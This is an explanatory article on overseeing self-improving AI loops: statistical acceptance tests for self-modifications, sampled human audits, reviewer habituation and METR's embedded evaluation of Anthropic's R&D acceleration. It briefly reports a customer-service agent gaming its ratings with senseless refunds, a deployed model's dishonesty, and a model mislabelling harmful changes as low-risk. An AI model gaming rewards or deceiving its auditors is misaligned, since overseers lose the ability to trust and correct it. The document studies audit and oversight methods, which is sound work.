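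- The test data are fresh. The system may draw new random samples from a fixed pool, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool, which the system can gradually learn to fit.
- Every attempt counts. Failed and interrupted tests use up their share of the budget, and restarting the program must not reset it.
- The system installs exactly what it tested. A test of one trained model doesn't show that its training recipe is better, because another run of the same recipe might produce a worse model.

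Under the first condition, the system can't rewrite itself as freely as the original Gödel machine could. The guarantee also covers only the average score, and a change that raises the average can still cause rare but severe failures.

### How much evidence a test needs

For a simple test with a fixed sample size, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired observations that is sufficient to detect a true gain μ with probability 1 − β:

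n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of two points (μ = 0.02) and an 80% chance of detecting it (β = 0.2), the first factor is 5,000. With the budget divided as above, the second factor is about 10.2 at the first attempt and 16.3 at the tenth. The test therefore needs about 51,000 paired observations at the first attempt and 82,000 at the tenth. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of roughly $350 per 60 tasks, running the candidate alone on 51,000 tasks would cost about $300,000.

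This bound allows for scores that vary as much as possible, so sharper tests can need far fewer observations. If the two versions get different results on only 10% of items, a standard approximation for paired tests gives about 2,000 observations at the first attempt and 4,300 at the tenth. Doubling the gain to be detected cuts the required number to a quarter.

Later attempts need more evidence because their share of the error budget is smaller. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a test limited to 512 observations would detect a small real advantage. Their betting test detected it 28.7% of the time at a 5% error rate, but only 4.6% of the time at the error rate allowed for the tenth attempt. No test with 512 observations could have detected it more than 14.6% of the time at that lower error rate. They also prove that under certain limits on the evidence available to each attempt, the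 system will eventually stop accepting changes. Collecting more evidence for later attempts may avoid this.

### False acceptances in simulations

Wu and colleagues counted false acceptances exactly by using a small problem in which they knew the effect of every change. A program estimated the integrals of 36 functions, and each proposal changed how finely the program divided the interval. The program's score was the share of functions it integrated within a set error. They ran each acceptance rule 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run. Screening compared the program with and without the proposed change on eight randomly drawn functions, and a confirmation test could use up to 1,024 further draws.

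| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Paired observations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test from a 5% total budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Every run with a false acceptance under screening alone included a harmful change, but the average final score was only about two points lower. When the researchers required more accurate integrals, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same score as the confirmed versions with far fewer observations. The total budget had no advantage over separate tests in either case.

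The total budget did reduce errors in a second simulation, with artificial gains and losses. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate tests. But nearly all of the prevented errors were acceptances of changes with no effect, and the total budget also rejected more real improvements. In the setting with the smallest gains, it accepted about 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests.

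Wu and colleagues also tried the full procedure on an image classifier. The first candidate beat the incumbent by 11.9 points over 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, and the system adopted it. The second had scored 0.43 points higher than its parent on the development images but showed no gain in the confirmation test, so the system rejected it. Each test took about half a minute, while the training took about four hours. Testing is quick when each item is one image, but much slower when each item is a long software task. With only two attempts, the experiment shows that the procedure runs but not how often it makes mistakes. The revised paper no longer counts several improvements from earlier experiments as certified, because the published error bounds do not support them.

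### PACE: one test per change

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies the betting test to agents that rewrite their own prompts. It compares each candidate with the incumbent on the same items, bets half its wealth on each item where they differ, and accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so the chance of at least one false acceptance still grows with the number of candidates.

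The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and a selection set of 40 items, which the loop reused in every round. In one setting, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it greatly improved the agent. A rule that kept any change with a higher score accepted 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement. Both rules raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 57 points. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with the simpler rule, but the simpler rule's results varied so much over five runs that the difference may be due to chance.

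The other setting had no large improvement to find, and the agent's answers varied randomly. The keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost nothing, and accuracy stayed about the same.

These results strongly support testing, but not this particular test, because an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well in both settings. The error rates are also rough, because ZayxShawn counted a change as false if it showed no gain on 120 separate items, and a real gain of one or two points can easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

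### Stricter rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang, whose experiments showed how the winner's curse inflates reported gains, found no such benefit over whole runs. They compared the keep-if-better rule with three alternatives:

- McNemar's test accepts the best candidate only if its lead on the items where the two versions differ is statistically significant at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
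- A calibrated rule uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how much proposals usually help or harm, and accepts a candidate only if its estimated true gain is positive.

The table shows the average gain in points on held-out items after 20 rounds with 16 selection items. The last row shows the total number of accepted changes across all 32 runs for each rule.

| Model and task | Keep if better | McNemar's test | Select, then confirm | Calibrated rule |
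|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| Harmful changes among those accepted | 19 of 69 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 31 | 15 of 50 |

McNemar's test prevented harmful changes only by accepting almost no changes. On TREC, where real improvements were available, it missed most of the possible gain. With 64 selection items, the test came closer to the keep-if-better rule on TREC, gaining 14.6 and 13.6 points compared with 18.5 and 19.8. With 16 items, the other two rules ended an average of about two points below keep-if-better across the four settings, a difference that could be due to chance.

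Hu and Tang tested PACE only on single decisions, each with freshly drawn items. With 16 items, the keep-if-better rule lost about half a point on average, and PACE avoided this loss. With 128 items, both rules raised accuracy, keep-if-better by 0.50 points and PACE by 0.43. In three exploratory whole runs on TREC with 64 items, a betting test related to PACE gained 16.0 points from three accepted changes, while the keep-if-better rule gained 17.8 points from 13 changes, two of them harmful.

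Both studies found that tests prevent harmful changes, but they differ on whether this produces a better system. Several features of the experiments could explain the difference. In ZayxShawn's experiments, there was either one very large improvement or none, so rejecting almost every other change lost little. On TREC, useful changes kept appearing, and many were too small for a strict test to confirm.

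The size of the selection set matters for the same reason. To accept a change, PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is a lead of 20 points on 40 items but 50 points on 16. This requirement can make PACE miss real gains. In a weaker version of ZayxShawn's first experiment, where a real gain of about 18 points was available, PACE achieved 14 on average and the keep-if-better rule achieved 18, although 17% of the changes accepted by the keep-if-better rule were harmful.

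Lock-in may also have made the keep-if-better rule stricter in Hu and Tang's loops, which scored each instruction once and stored the result. Their 16-item loops accepted only about two changes per run. ZayxShawn's agents gave randomly varying answers, so scoring the same prompt again could produce a different result. New random variation in each round may be why the same rule accepted 13 to 21 changes there.

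Neither study met the conditions for a guarantee over a whole run, because both reused their items, and Hu and Tang's loops also chose the best of up to four candidates before testing it. A strict test is most useful where mistakes are harmful or hard to undo and there are enough items to detect the gains that proposals usually bring. With 16 items and prompt edits that are easy to reverse, a strict test can do more harm by rejecting improvements than good by blocking bad changes.

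### An agent that tests edits to its own weights

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a working loop built around paired tests. The agent, based on Qwen3.5-27B, does household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Between working periods, it spends a "night" studying logs of its practice tasks and editing its own weights with short programs, without any training.

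The agent can request up to 20 rounds of computation per night to examine its internal activations or test an edit. Each test runs the edited and unedited versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds. The software reports the difference with its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, and labels any difference within two standard errors of zero as noise. If an edit looks good, the agent can request one confirmation test on 256 tasks that it could not use earlier that night. It should keep the edit if the targeted failure has clearly decreased and the share of completed tasks has not clearly fallen.

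The agent kept one edit in four nights. In its logs, about a third of its steps were wasted because it reached the length limit before choosing an action. On the second night, it changed one part of an early attention layer to shorten its reasoning, and wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points during confirmation. On new tasks, the edited agent completed 45.2%, compared with 41.6% for the original, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2).

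The fourth night shows why the confirmation is necessary. An edit had seemed to help the agent complete more tasks in its small practice tests, but it did not improve results on the reserved tasks, so the agent withdrew it. With this threshold, an edit that has no effect has about a 2% chance of looking clearly better in one test. In 13 independent tests of such edits, the number of tests the agent ran on the second night, the chance that at least one would look clearly better would be about 26%.

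Unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, the loop doesn't limit errors over its whole run. Only 300 tasks were available for confirmations, so any two confirmations share at least 212 tasks, and over many nights the reserved tasks would become another selection set. Fan and colleagues describe the improvement as continual, but the loop kept only one edit, which is little evidence of that.

### When "not worse" adds up to worse

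Requiring that completed tasks have "not clearly fallen" is much weaker than requiring evidence that they haven't fallen. On the new tasks, the edited and original agents got different results in about 27% of paired episodes. If confirmations vary as much, their standard error is about 3.3 points, and the test would miss a true fall of 5 points about two-thirds of the time. A loop that repeatedly accepts changes this way could get steadily worse at its main task while fixing narrow failures.

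The same problem occurs in medicine, where a non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the current one. If each approved treatment becomes the standard for the next, small losses can accumulate, which researchers call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studies this risk for medical algorithms that developers keep updating after approval.

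Suppose an algorithm is 90% accurate, and a regulator approves any update that is less than one percentage point worse than the version before it. Ten updates that each lose 0.8 points would all be approved, leaving the algorithm at 82%, even if every test were perfectly accurate. Feng and colleagues found that this gradual decline, called bio-creep, occurred frequently in simulations of simple approval policies. They propose two alternatives, one that limits the number of bad approvals and one that limits their proportion.

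Comparing each update with the original version as well as its predecessor would expose the decline. In the example, the second update is 1.6 points worse than the original, so it would fail a one-point limit. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids the problem by requiring a real improvement every time, but it would also reject a change that keeps accuracy the same and makes the system cheaper to run.

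The result of even a strict test can become outdated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that repeated hypothesis tests limit errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. If a hospital's patients or equipment change, an update that did better in the developer's tests may no longer do better in use.

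## Human audit of the loop

Human auditors can check whether a higher score still reflects what people want, while a statistical test can show only that a new version scores higher than the old one. The simulated customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds earned high ratings, so its records showed success, but a person reading a few of its conversations would have seen refunds that made no sense. Auditors can also check whether the model's reviews were right and look for harm that no test covers, such as the dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 that was discovered only after deployment.

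Auditors need to look at what the changed system does, because people were worse than models at guessing a dataset's side effects by reading it.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

An audit also depends on auditors who keep looking for faults. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each done at least ten reviews of pull requests by coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

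The researchers split each reviewer's record at its midpoint in time. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early part to 36.8% in the late part. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

The paper's headline figure is larger, a 14.5-point rise in approval. The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, and approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. But these groups pool everyone's reviews. If experience means the number of reviews a person had done so far, as the paper's description suggests, the last group comes only from the busiest reviewers, who may always have approved more. The 6.7-point rise is the safer figure because it compares the same people with themselves. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the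 last.

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Better agents over time. If agents had simply improved during 2025, approval should follow the date. In separate regressions for 343 reviewers, it followed experience instead. This is hard to establish, though, because a reviewer's experience and the date always rise together.
- Easier changes. The median size of the agents' requests did not fall.
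- General leniency. In the same projects, approval of human-written requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This control compares monthly totals, not the same individuals over time.
- One improving product. Reviewers who handled several agents became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, 9 to 10 points. But all of the main agents received updates that year.

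The researchers acknowledge that none of these controls measures the quality of the code. They interpret the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers comment mainly when they find something wrong. If the code improved, equally careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less. The median wait between the opening of a request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't settle the question because most of that time may have passed in a queue. A direct test would be to insert known faults into some requests and count how many each reviewer catches early and late.

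In contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written requests. Both results could be true if more requests get a review but each review is lighter. The new reviews may also be less independent than they look. In 40.1% of cases, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined its request, whereas 21.5% of human-written requests lacked an independent reviewer. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

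### Auditing a random sample

Nobody has to check every change to learn how many are bad. Suppose 2% of a loop's changes are bad and an auditor checks n of them, chosen at random. The chance that all n are good is 0.98 raised to the power n. For 150 checks this is about 5%, so the audit finds at least one bad change with 95% probability. In general, if a share p of changes is bad, the chance of finding at least one is

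1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p checks. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad change. The last column shows what happens if the auditor notices only half of them.

| Share of changes that are bad | Checks needed | Checks needed if the auditor notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If the sample is random, the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many changes the loop makes. An audit of 150 changes is about as informative for a million changes as for 10,000. A person should draw the sample after the loop's decisions are final, so that nothing in the loop can treat audited changes differently.

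Finding a bad change is easier than measuring how common bad changes are. If a developer checks 150 changes and finds three bad ones, the best estimate of the rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. If the developer finds none, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2%.

Auditing a sample also leaves most errors in place. If 200 of 10,000 changes are bad, checking 150 changes will find about three of the bad ones. In the earlier model of accumulating errors, such an audit would barely raise the share of errors removed each round. Developers can instead use it to decide when to pause the loop and search for more errors of the same kind.

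The developer should decide in advance what result triggers a pause, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. Suppose a 1% rate of bad changes is tolerable and a 5% rate is not. A rule to pause after finding five or more bad changes in a sample of 150 would pause the loop after about 2% of audits if the true rate were 1%, and after about 87% if it were 5%. With weekly audits and a true rate of 1%, the loop would pause unnecessarily about once a year.

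### Correcting model verdicts with a few human ones

A loop often has a model's verdict on every change and a person's verdict on very few. The two can be combined. Suppose models approve 90% of 10,000 changes. People then check a random 200 of them and approve 80%, while the models approved 91% of the same 200. In the sample, the models were 11 points too generous, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 90 − 11, or 79%. Written out, with M for the models' approval rate and H for the people's:

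estimate = M(all changes) + [H(sample) − M(sample)]

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average no matter how poor the models are, as long as the sample is random and the human verdicts are correct. If people make the same mistakes as the models, the correction does not remove those mistakes.

The estimate comes mostly from the human sample, which alone would have given 80%. The models' 10,000 verdicts shifted it by only one point, correcting for a slightly higher share of model-approved changes in the sample than in the full set.

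The models add more precision when they agree with people more often. Suppose that in the sample of 200, people rejected 26 changes that the models had approved and approved 4 that the models had rejected. The corrected estimate would then have a margin of error of about 5.2 points, only slightly better than the 5.5 points from the human verdicts alone. If the models and people had disagreed on only 4% of changes, equally in both directions, the margin would be about 2.9 points. An audit without model verdicts would need about 740 human checks to match that.

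The same arithmetic works with measured outcomes in place of human opinions. A developer with predicted gains for 10,000 changes can run 200 of them, chosen at random, find the average gap between prediction and result, and correct the total. The correction applies only to that model and that stream of changes, so the developer needs a new sample when either one shifts, as both do in a self-improving loop.

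### Where to look and what to hide

An edit to an agent's permissions or tests deserves more attention than a reworded error message because it can do more damage. Suppose 500 of 10,000 changes are high-risk and 10% of these are bad, compared with 1% of the other 9,500. A purely random audit of 200 changes would include about ten high-risk ones and find about three bad changes in total. Auditing 100 changes from each group instead would find about 11.

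To estimate the overall rate of bad changes from such an audit, the developer has to weight the results, because each high-risk check represents five changes and each low-risk check represents 95. One bad change among the low-risk checks therefore adds almost a percentage point to the estimate. In this example, the risk-weighted audit finds nearly four times as many bad changes as the random audit, but its estimate of the overall rate is slightly less precise.

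Every change must have some chance of being selected for human audit. If a model assigns the risk labels, it may label a harmful change low-risk for the same reason it approved the change. Only checks of changes labeled low-risk can reveal this error.

The auditor should also judge the outcome before seeing the model's prediction. Someone who has just read that an edit "fixes the timeout and breaks nothing" may check only whether the timeout is fixed. If auditors write down their own verdict first and then compare it with the prediction, the record contains two separate judgements. A laboratory unsure whether hiding the prediction is worth the effort can show it to a random half of its auditors and compare how many faults each half finds.

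Planting known faults among the items auditors review helps estimate how many faults they miss, and so how far to trust the audit. If auditors catch 15 of 20 planted faults, they probably miss about a quarter of real ones too, so a measured fault rate of 2% suggests a true rate of about 2.7%. This estimate works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Some effects take time to appear, so auditors can recheck a random sample of changes a month or two after installation. They can check whether each change still has its predicted effect, whether users have reported new problems, and whether later changes depend on it. Where possible, the developer should rerun the current version with only that change removed, to separate its effect from those of later changes.

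### Human labels that decide when training stops

A small set of human labels can also control a loop without entering its training data. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, trained a language model to judge answers, using rewards that came from the model itself. The loop works like this:

1. The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning, and decides "yes" or "no" on each criterion. It does this eight times for the same answer.
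2. A copy of the same model reads each explanation and scores the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 4.
3. Training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely, and the copy takes on the updated weights.

No human label affects the reward, so the loop could drift without anyone noticing. An early version drifted because the copy also gave its scores as "yes" or "no", and training made the model say "yes" more often in both roles. Rewards rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed the same. Switching the copy to a numerical score removed this shortcut, and accuracy then rose along with the reward.

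To detect later drift, the researchers kept 100 prompts with human-verified labels. Every ten training steps they measured the judge's accuracy A on these prompts and the copy's average scoring error e, as a share of the 0-to-4 scale. They combined the two in an index:

V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3

The error counts double because training compares pairs of scores, and the errors in two scores can add up when one is subtracted from the other. The loop runs for its full budget and then goes back to the version with the highest V, although a developer could use the same index to stop training early.

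For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, V peaked at 0.742 near step 130 of 200. The table compares the model at that point with the model before and after training. The figures are percentages of correct judgements, except in the last row.

| Test | Before | Step 130 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, human-verified labels | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| All criteria, similar prompts | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
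| Medical answers | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| Professional tasks | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |
| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Accuracy on the hard criteria was still rising at the end, so a developer who watched only that number would have kept the final version. But the human labels for the copy's scores showed that the copy became less accurate after step 130, even as the judge seemed to improve. The other tests, which played no part in the choice, confirm that the earlier version was better.

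A hundred prompts give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval for the peak of 0.685 to 0.797. Still, when the researchers repeated the choice on parts of the set, they always selected step 130 or 140. For a larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, stopping mattered little, and the final version was even better at choosing between two answers. Because the 100 prompts are used to select the stopping point, a developer who reuses them over many training runs would need fresh labels.

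### Auditing a laboratory's own loop

These methods apply to individual changes or models, but a laboratory that uses AI to build its next AI is itself a loop. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged in September that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

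The number has already entered public debate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, cited it to Anthropic's chief executive. The number would be straightforward to check. People could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings, and the correction described above would turn the result into an estimate for the whole company.

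Even an accurate share of tasks would not show how much faster research is going. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller because of time spent waiting for experiments.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead tried to measure the pace of progress directly. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, surveys, spending on agents and about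 15 interviews.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

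METR's own conclusion is less precise than this interval. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including the models of all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

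It is also unclear whether the index measures what it is meant to. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

It is even harder to say how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Nobody can observe how the company would have progressed without Claude, so this remains a judgement based on indirect evidence.

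Some of that evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the latest internal model as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had raised a similar objection in May to Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a survey of model use provided little evidence for the report's conclusion, because the sample was small and people find it difficult to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

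Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and state which findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

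That reason may be sound, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR also found a discrepancy that an auditor who had seen only the public report would have missed. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. "Less than two" correctly describes 1.97, but a reader would hardly guess the number from it.

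### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

The acceleration assessment was a single project, but Anthropic has also promised continuing access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. By 15 October, six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

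Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these publicly as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. As written, Anthropic's right is narrower than the one it used in the November assessment.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

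Other companies have made less detailed promises. OpenAI had promised a similar approach as of mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a voluntary White House agreement on independent evaluations.

The companies choose their own evaluators and can end a voluntary arrangement, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be cautious about criticizing them. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its work, though laboratories give it access and free use of their models. Its willingness to publish findings that contradict Anthropic's reports is some evidence of independence. That evidence would be stronger if someone other than the company had chosen the evaluator.

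### Can people keep pace?

A common objection to human audit is that AI systems produce changes faster than people can examine them. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a familiar complaint among software developers, some of whom conclude that AI reviewers should take over.

Auditing every change is impractical when a loop runs fast. If a loop makes 1,000 changes a day and each takes half an hour to audit, checking them all would occupy more than 60 people full-time. But auditing a random sample of 150 changes a week would take 75 hours, which is full-time work for about two people, and that workload would stay the same if the loop sped up tenfold.

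Sampling only partly solves the problem. At a 2% error rate, this loop would install about 140 bad changes a week, and the audit would find three of them. Catching very rare but disastrous errors requires thousands of checks, and each check takes longer as the changes become more complicated. At some point, people may no longer be able to tell whether a change is good by examining it. They could still judge many of its results, such as whether a program crashes, but not harms that are slow or well hidden.

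Delay is also a problem when auditing a whole laboratory. On the same day as its assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a report Anthropic had issued in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came 16 weeks after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, according to The Indian Express. If progress runs at twice its earlier pace, a 16-week delay covers as much progress as 32 weeks did before.

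A warning that arrives after two more models have been built can't prevent what those models have already done. Evaluators permanently based inside a company may shorten the delay because they don't have to negotiate access and collect data from scratch each time.

The developer also chooses how fast a loop runs. In the example of 1,000 changes a day, the developer could let low-risk, reversible changes through with only a random audit and hold the riskiest 5% until a person has examined them. That would mean 50 checks a day, or 25 hours of work, which three or four people could do. If the reviewers fell behind, the risky changes would wait.
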